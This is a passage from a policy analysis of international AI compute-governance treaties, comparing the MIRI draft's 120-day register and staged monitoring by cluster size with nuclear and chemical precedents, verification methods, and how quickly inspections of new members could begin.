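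A slow start would also have different effects under the two rules on training. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an overworked agency would approve a run by default if it neither answered nor extended the period. In the November draft, a shortage of inspectors would delay the run.

Two powers that inspect each other can probably start sooner than a third-party inspectorate. The United States built an inspection agency for the INF Treaty in about five months, and the November draft relies on existing intelligence services. Baker and colleagues agree that a third-party inspectorate may take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence capabilities of major states. They add that the inspected state may find it easier to trust a third party not to steal information or sabotage equipment. This would matter a great deal to a smaller country that was asked to admit American and Chinese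 inspectors but could not join the agreement's council without the two powers' consent.

### What could start on the first day

A register can be ready long before anyone can verify how the registered chips are being used. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: establishing that a state has described its AI computing accurately, that this computing follows the rules, that known clusters are not being used for anything undeclared, and that no clusters are hidden. The first and last tasks resemble the distinction nuclear inspectors make between a correct declaration and a complete one.

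They assessed possible methods partly by how fast states could set them up. Their findings and those of Scher and colleagues suggest roughly this order.

| Method | When it could start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National intelligence, including satellite images | Already in use | Other states cannot easily check the findings |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | At short notice | A small, loyal group may keep a secret |
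| Inspectors who count chips at declared sites | Once trained staff have access | A count does not show what the chips compute |
| Switching chips off and confirming it | Once trained staff have access | Stops permitted uses as well |
| Sensors for power use and other physical signs | After development, manufacture and installation | Gives only approximate results |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | After similar work; the strongest versions need redesigned equipment | Misses some traffic if placed too far from the chips |
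| Security features inside the chips | Probably years | States may be able to defeat the existing ones |

The methods near the top rely mainly on people. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes implementation-ready because they need no new technology and large AI projects involve many people who might talk. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. This advantage may not last, because fewer people will know what a project is doing as AI takes over more of the engineering.

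The technical methods require a large industrial effort. For precise results, every AI chip in a data centre might need its own sensor, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate. If existing chips proved too insecure to monitor themselves, states might have to replace them. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing just four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

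Harack, Trager and colleagues give a similar timeline in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report published by an Oxford research group in July 2025. They judge that states could not verify rules on computing in data centres if they adopted them immediately, but could after five years of serious effort. Elsewhere they give the time needed as "within a few years". Under one of their schemes, states would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build another data centre, checked by both sides, where they could test each other's claims without revealing secrets.

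Harack and colleagues' estimate is deliberately cautious. They assume that developers can spread training over many small sites, that better algorithms will quickly reduce the computing needed, and that even military and intelligence uses may need detailed checks. An agreement with narrower rules could start sooner. According to Baker and colleagues, if the agreement only capped how many chips a state owns, inspectors would need to look for undeclared clusters but not check what the declared ones were computing. A register would make roughly this kind of inspection possible.

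Scher and colleagues want physical access for inspectors to fill the gap in the meantime. Scher and Lisa Thiergart had already considered this use of physical inspection in 2024. Under the draft, inspectors would initially have continuing access to the chips, and remote monitoring could replace some visits later. Scher and colleagues also suggest connecting chips with low-bandwidth cables. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one, so slow cables would make training impractical while still allowing finished models to run.

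One estimate is that ideal monitoring features inside chips would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might be ready in months. Fitting the features to existing chips could take another one or two years, and producing enough new chips might take four. On those figures, robust remote monitoring would arrive three to seven years after work began if states adapted old chips, or six to nine if they waited for new ones, far too late for a 120-day deadline.

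Military and intelligence sites would be the hardest to deal with early on. The draft allows them fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring, but the automated methods are not ready. For the first few years, a government might have to either let foreign inspectors into its most secret data centres or switch those centres off. It would be tempted to insist on weaker checks instead, which the draft's flexible wording might allow.

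Baker and colleagues designed their methods for operations with thousands of high-end chips running for months, and warn that much lower limits could intrude on consumer hardware. They equate the computing power of about 50 high-end gaming cards with that of 16 H100s. Their conclusions about what states could eventually verify are therefore of little use for judging the smallest clusters in the MIRI register.

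The published setup times also do not fully account for how AI has changed. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously pose much danger of speeding up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on preventing new training. They warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models improved. Models have since become much more capable, so an inspectorate starting now would probably also have to monitor how people use existing models.

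### The gradual route

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. An appendix describes a six-stage path towards it. They call this path a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, though elsewhere in the paper they say they propose a staged implementation.

| Stage | Main steps |
|---|---|
| 1. First transparency measures | The United States and China issue a joint declaration, make limited disclosures about chips and research, and begin work on verification |
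| 2. Regular communication | They exchange confidential annual reports, including data-centre locations, and announce major training runs in advance |
| 3. Commitments and tests | They negotiate limits and test ways to monitor chip use; other countries join in |
| 4. The agreement | The full treaty takes effect |
| 5. Preparation for superintelligence | Governments and researchers work on safety, unemployment, misuse and concentration of power |
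| 6. Safe development | The world applies the solutions |

None of the stages has a date. The 120 days would begin only in the fourth stage, after the two leading powers had exchanged data-centre locations and tested the monitoring. For the register, they might mostly need to update what they had already shared. A country that joined after the fourth stage might have done none of this, which is another reason to give it a clear deadline of its own.

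The book favors moving faster. A note to its version acknowledges that governments might prefer smaller steps first, but advises against this, arguing that the situation is already out of control and may not become clearer in time.

Belfield took a more gradual view in July 2025, treating inspections as a long-term goal. He noted that the IAEA's model safeguards agreement came about thirteen years after the agency's founding, which is a useful warning against expecting a new AI agency to start with finished rules. But most of those years passed before the NPT existed, and the IAEA's board approved the model within about a year of the treaty taking effect, so the delay had more to do with politics than with the time needed to write inspection rules.

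Waiting also creates a problem for AI that it did not create for nuclear material. A bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did in 1970, but developers need less computing each year to train a model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing required falls by a factor of three a year. If the first three stages took three years at that rate, it would fall by a factor of 27. To give the same assurance as a limit of 16 H100s today, the register would then need a limit of about 0.6 H100s, which is less than a single chip.

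## Monitoring a new member of an AI agency at once or in stages

Because training gets cheaper every year, a new member of an AI agreement could achieve more during a grace period than a new NPT member could with the same reactor. An AI agency could respond by monitoring all of a newcomer's chips from the day it joins, or it could start with the largest data centres and add the rest later. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring in stages in an appendix to the MIRI draft. Their schedule is for the founding parties, but it could also apply to later joiners if the days were counted from the date the agreement took effect for each.

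### MIRI's schedule by cluster size

| Clusters above this many H100-equivalents | Monitoring in place by | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | National officials and foreign inspectors go to the major data centres to stop anyone removing chips; every owner of a covered cluster must report it to the government |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Officials trace chips through server makers' sales records; inspectors investigate sites with unusual power use, including aluminium smelters |
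| 100 | Day 100 | Owners move clusters of under 1,000 into secured facilities, and inspectors accompany the larger transfers |
| 16 | Year 2 | Governments search for the remaining small clusters, while other countries look for secret state projects |

Inspecting the largest clusters first brings most of the chips under monitoring early, because a few very large clusters hold most of them. Suppose a country joins with one cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents, five of 2,000 and sixty of 50. By day 10, inspectors would have visited six of its 66 sites and covered 91 per cent of its computing capacity. Scher and colleagues get a similar pattern from a statistical curve fitted to data on real AI supercomputers.

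The largest clusters are also the easiest to see from outside. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, so the chips in a cluster of 10,000 draw 7 megawatts. Sites of that size usually have their own substations and give off heat that satellites can detect. The chips in a cluster of 100 draw only 70 kilowatts. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 chips, somewhat useful at 1,000 and no help at 100. To find small clusters, a government would need slower methods, such as sting operations and offers to buy chips from their owners.

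The last date in the schedule conflicts with the 120-day rule in Article V of the same draft. Under the appendix, owners should have reported all covered clusters by day 100, so the conflict may be smaller if the two years are meant only for clusters that nobody reported. But the appendix's summary table puts the registration of the smallest clusters in year 2, and Article V also sets 120 days for consolidation. Article V would presumably prevail because the appendix is commentary, not treaty text, so a party that followed the appendix could be in breach from day 121.

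### How the dates match training times

Scher and colleagues do not explain how they chose the dates, but they list them beside the time each size of cluster would need to reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP, and the dates nearly match those times. At the speed the draft assumes for an H100, a single chip would need 11,691 days to reach the limit, and a cluster would need 11,691 days divided by its number of chips.

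| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Date in the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 days | Year 2 |

Except for the largest clusters, each size in the table comes under monitoring at about the time it could first finish a forbidden run. A cluster of 100,000 could finish eight such runs in the first day, but it is also the hardest to hide, and inspectors should already be there.

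The deadlines match the time needed for a forbidden run only for the smallest clusters in each tier. A cluster of 9,000 is slightly too small for the day 1 tier, so its deadline is day 10, although it could finish a run in 1.3 days. A cluster of 900 needs 13 days, and its deadline is day 100. Either could finish seven forbidden runs before its deadline. More tiers would narrow these gaps. A simple rule could give each cluster as many days as it needs to reach the limit, but owners and officials might find fixed tiers easier to follow.

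The draft also sets a stricter limit that the schedule does not seem to reflect. Further training of a model that existed before the agreement may use no more than 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. A cluster of 100 could reach that in 12 days and a cluster of 16 in 73 days, well before the dates the schedule sets for them. A newcomer would not have to build its own model first, because by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download.

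These times assume that every chip works on one run without interruption. Scher and colleagues call their assumed speed realistic but optimistic, so an actual developer would probably take longer.

### Older grace periods measured in training runs

The table applies the same arithmetic to the older deadlines. It shows roughly how many runs of 10^24 FLOP a cluster could complete in each period if an AI agreement copied that deadline.

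| Grace period | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days (chemical declarations) | 26 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 120 days (the MIRI register) | 103 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 180 days (first Additional Protocol declaration) | 154 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 18 months (NPT safeguards agreement) | 469 | 47 | 4.7 | 0.75 |

The table is only an illustration, since the older treaties were not written for chips and the MIRI draft would make all of these runs illegal from the start. It shows how much a country could do before anyone had the means to check.

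A country that wanted a powerful model would also be more likely to spend the time on one large run than on dozens of small ones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) suggests how large that run would have to be. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. At the draft's assumed speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents could do that much computing in 117 days, just inside the 120-day deadline. Over eighteen months, about 2,100 would be enough.

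A newcomer with that many chips would not necessarily get a model as good as Claude, because it might lack Anthropic's methods and data. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. He also says that outside estimates of the computing behind Claude models have usually been too high. An agency that relied on such estimates might therefore focus on clusters larger than the ones that matter.

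In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying computing, because unmonitored clusters may soon be able to train dangerous models. Another user replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the most capable ones may have needed more. The reply is fair, but a model somewhat behind the frontier could still be well beyond what the draft's limit was meant to allow.

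### How better algorithms lengthen a grace period

Efficiency gains make the later dates in the schedule riskier than the table suggests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms increase efficiency about sixfold a year, twice the rate in the MIRI draft. At that rate, efficiency would grow about 15-fold over eighteen months, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of the period would match one of almost 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at the start.

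The two-year tier is the most exposed. If the amount a chip can do grows sixfold a year, 100 chips at the end of the two years could do what 3,600 could do at the start, and the schedule gives clusters of 3,600 only ten days. At the draft's own rate of threefold a year, 100 chips could do what 900 could do at the start.

Progress may now be faster still. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and concludes that AI has probably already doubled the company's overall rate of progress compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Overall progress includes more than algorithmic efficiency, but if efficiency also improved twice as fast as Ho and colleagues estimated, it would rise 216-fold in eighteen months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate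 that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

The MIRI draft would ban most research of this kind, which should slow the gains if countries obey. It also lets the head of the technical body change the training limits and the cluster size immediately when waiting would be dangerous. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. A country that joins in 2030 should therefore not automatically get tiers that MIRI calculated from 2025 algorithms.

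### What an immediate start could prevent

The main reason to begin monitoring at once is that inspectors cannot undo a training run, which produces a file that its owner can copy and store anywhere. Nuclear inspectors who arrive late can still weigh and seal the plutonium they find, but AI inspectors would have no reliable way to find every copy of a model.

A country could also train its model before joining, and no start date for inspections can prevent that. Starting inspections immediately prevents only the training runs that would otherwise take place between joining and the first inspection.

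Delay also gives a government time to hide chips, which are easier to move than reactors or missile bases. Scher and colleagues concede that a staged approach creates more opportunities to do so. A schedule based on size also rewards splitting clusters, because a government could break a cluster of 1,100 into twelve sets of about 90 and move its date from day 10 to year 2. Article V forbids splitting clusters to evade the rules, but inspectors can't prove a violation unless they know the chips exist.

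Here too, a government determined to cheat would probably act before joining. An immediate inspection would be more effective against a government that had not yet decided what to hide, or a company trying to keep its chips out of the register without the government's help.

There is little disagreement about the largest sites, since even the staged schedule starts monitoring them on day 1. The dispute is mainly about clusters of 16 to 10,000 chips.

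### What stages would make easier

An agency may not have enough inspectors to visit every site at once. Scher and colleagues suggest that tiers would let monitoring expand as the ability to find clusters improves. In the invented country, an immediate start would require teams at 66 sites on the first day, while the schedule requires a team at one. But a shortage of inspectors does not justify a two-year wait. American teams visited nearly two Soviet missile sites a day in 1988, and at that pace 66 sites would take about five weeks.

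Continuous monitoring takes more staff than a single visit. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that expense may be one reason New START dropped the permanent monitoring of missile factories that START I had allowed. An agency could therefore make an early count at every small site and station inspectors only at the large ones. A country that joins an established agency will probably wait less time for inspectors than the founders did, unless many countries join at about the same time.

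Monitoring in stages also allows time to develop technical methods that are not ready. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a review by American, Chinese and other researchers, concludes that methods for checking AI commitments vary in maturity and need more research and testing, together with public authorities and industry. This is a good reason to introduce complex monitoring of chip use later, but it does little to justify delaying the chip count, which inspectors can do with existing methods.

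Secrecy is harder to deal with. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed method for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might have exposed proprietary information. They expect governments to accept openness about AI roughly in proportion to how dangerous they think it is. A short delay would give a new member time to separate sensitive work from what inspectors need to see, but it would still have secrets to protect when the delay ended. The MIRI draft's special methods for sensitive sites are better suited to this problem because they have no end date, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties might find them unfair.

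Poorer countries may find a fast start difficult for other reasons. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which produced the draft, warns in a post that small countries may hesitate to join because parties share the cost of monitoring countries outside the agreement. That cost is large relative to their economies, and they have less intelligence capacity of their own. The team proposes technical assistance and cost-sharing, and expects the founders to do much of the groundwork while it is most expensive.

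This help would probably remove more of the burden than a later date would. A poor country is likely to have few covered clusters, so its first register may be short. If it hosts a very large data centre for a foreign company, the company would already have an inventory. A small administration would find it harder to pass a law that lets officials demand the inventory and enter the building, but it can do that before the country joins.

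Supporters of stages also worry that a fast start would keep countries out. The chemical convention is modest evidence against this, since it has 193 parties despite its 30-day deadline for declarations and its prompt inspections of weapons sites. But many of its founders declared late without serious consequences, so they may not have taken the deadline seriously when they joined. An AI agency that enforced its deadlines strictly might discourage more countries from joining. Access to chips would encourage them to join, at least if they cannot make their own.

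### Designs in between

An agency could start monitoring a new member early and increase the monitoring gradually. Some possible designs have support in published AI proposals, while others are inferred from other treaties.

| Design | Support in AI proposals | Precedent in other treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Declare everything at once, inspect by size | MIRI's appendix makes owners report all covered clusters on day 1 | Chemical Weapons Convention |
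| Freeze large training until inspectors arrive | MIRI's draft requires inspectors' approval for training and can switch off chips that nobody can verify | Work stops at chemical weapons factories before the first inspection |
| Withhold chips until the baseline inspection | Partial: MIRI ties chip sales to membership, but not to inspection | The NPT's ban on nuclear supplies without safeguards |
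| Withhold votes until the baseline inspection | None found | Indirect: suspension of Syria's rights after a breach |
| Apply the rules provisionally | None found | Syria in 2013, the CFE Treaty and the Additional Protocol |

A newcomer could hand over a list of its large data centres on the day it joins and a full register 30 days later, as Syria gave the OPCW an early list before its formal declaration. Inspectors would start with the largest sites. They could also visit a few small ones at random from the beginning, as the OPCW does with ordinary chemical plants, so that no owner could count on going two years without an inspection. The random visits and the 30-day limit are inferences.

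The declaration would be valuable even before anyone checked it. Other governments could compare it with sales records and their own intelligence, and a country that left out a cluster would be in breach at once. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a similar sequence for companies, which would regularly disclose how they divide their computing between customers, research and other uses. An independent auditor would verify the disclosures, and the companies would then move computing away from research that makes models more capable, in one example cutting it from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's computing. The proposal sets no dates for states, but it separates the duty to disclose from the work of checking.

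The MIRI draft requires inspectors to approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP, so a new member cannot lawfully start one before inspectors arrive. An agency could make this freeze easier to check by requiring the member to switch off its training clusters, or fit them with slow cables, until the baseline inspection. Slow cables would be much cheaper than a shutdown because the chips could still serve customers.

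A freeze would make a newcomer want inspectors to arrive quickly. The veto would also be less of a problem with a newcomer than with the founders, because a newcomer without a seat on the Executive Council could not block a finding that it had to switch off its chips. An ally on the council might still block it.

However, the agency would still have to verify the freeze. Satellite images might show that a large site had shut down, but they would not easily reveal whether a running site was training a new model or serving customers. Rival countries might also delay sending inspectors to hold a competitor back. The agency would therefore need a deadline for its inspectors to arrive, and perhaps the new member should have the right to bring in inspectors from a third country if the agency missed it.

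AI companies are discussing a related idea for their own training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan supports working on shared measures but points out that this one leaves out the later training. A treaty could usefully set a similar condition, allowing a newcomer to train only if monitoring was working, even if a set date had passed.

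An agency could **withhold chips or votes** by treating a new member as an outsider until inspectors had completed the baseline. The MIRI draft would instead make chip sales easier as soon as a country joins. It does apply similar caution to the machines that make chips. Even a party can buy those only with the Executive Council's consensus, because a country might join, build up an industry and then leave. The draft's rules are looser for the chips themselves, which go out of date within a few years.

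Holding back chips would pressure a country that joined in order to buy them. It would have much less effect on one that already had a large stock or could make its own, just as the NPT's supply ban had little effect on North Korea. It could also be unfair to a country that was ready for inspection when the agency was not. To avoid this, sales could begin automatically if inspectors failed to come by an agreed date.

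Withholding votes looks like a weaker penalty. Wasil and colleagues cite the OPCW's suspension of some of Syria's rights, but that was a response to proven violations, and Syria's declaration stayed incomplete for years afterwards. Under the MIRI draft, an ordinary party has no vote on the Executive Council to lose. The penalty would matter only in an agency that gave its wider membership real power, and even there a government with something to hide might readily accept a few months without a vote.

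A government could **apply the rules provisionally** by agreeing to admit inspectors when it signs, while its parliament is still considering the agreement. Otherwise, if approval took a year, a cluster of 1,000 chips could complete 31 runs at the MIRI limit before inspections began. Scher and colleagues want countries to track their larger clusters and prepare secure sites before the agreement takes effect, but they do not propose applying its duties early.

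The government would need the legal power to send inspectors into private data centres before parliament had voted, and a company could challenge that power in court. Provisional application is also easy to end, as Iran showed with its Additional Protocol. The agency could block chip sales to the country until ratification, so a government that turned inspectors away before then would not get the benefit it had joined for.
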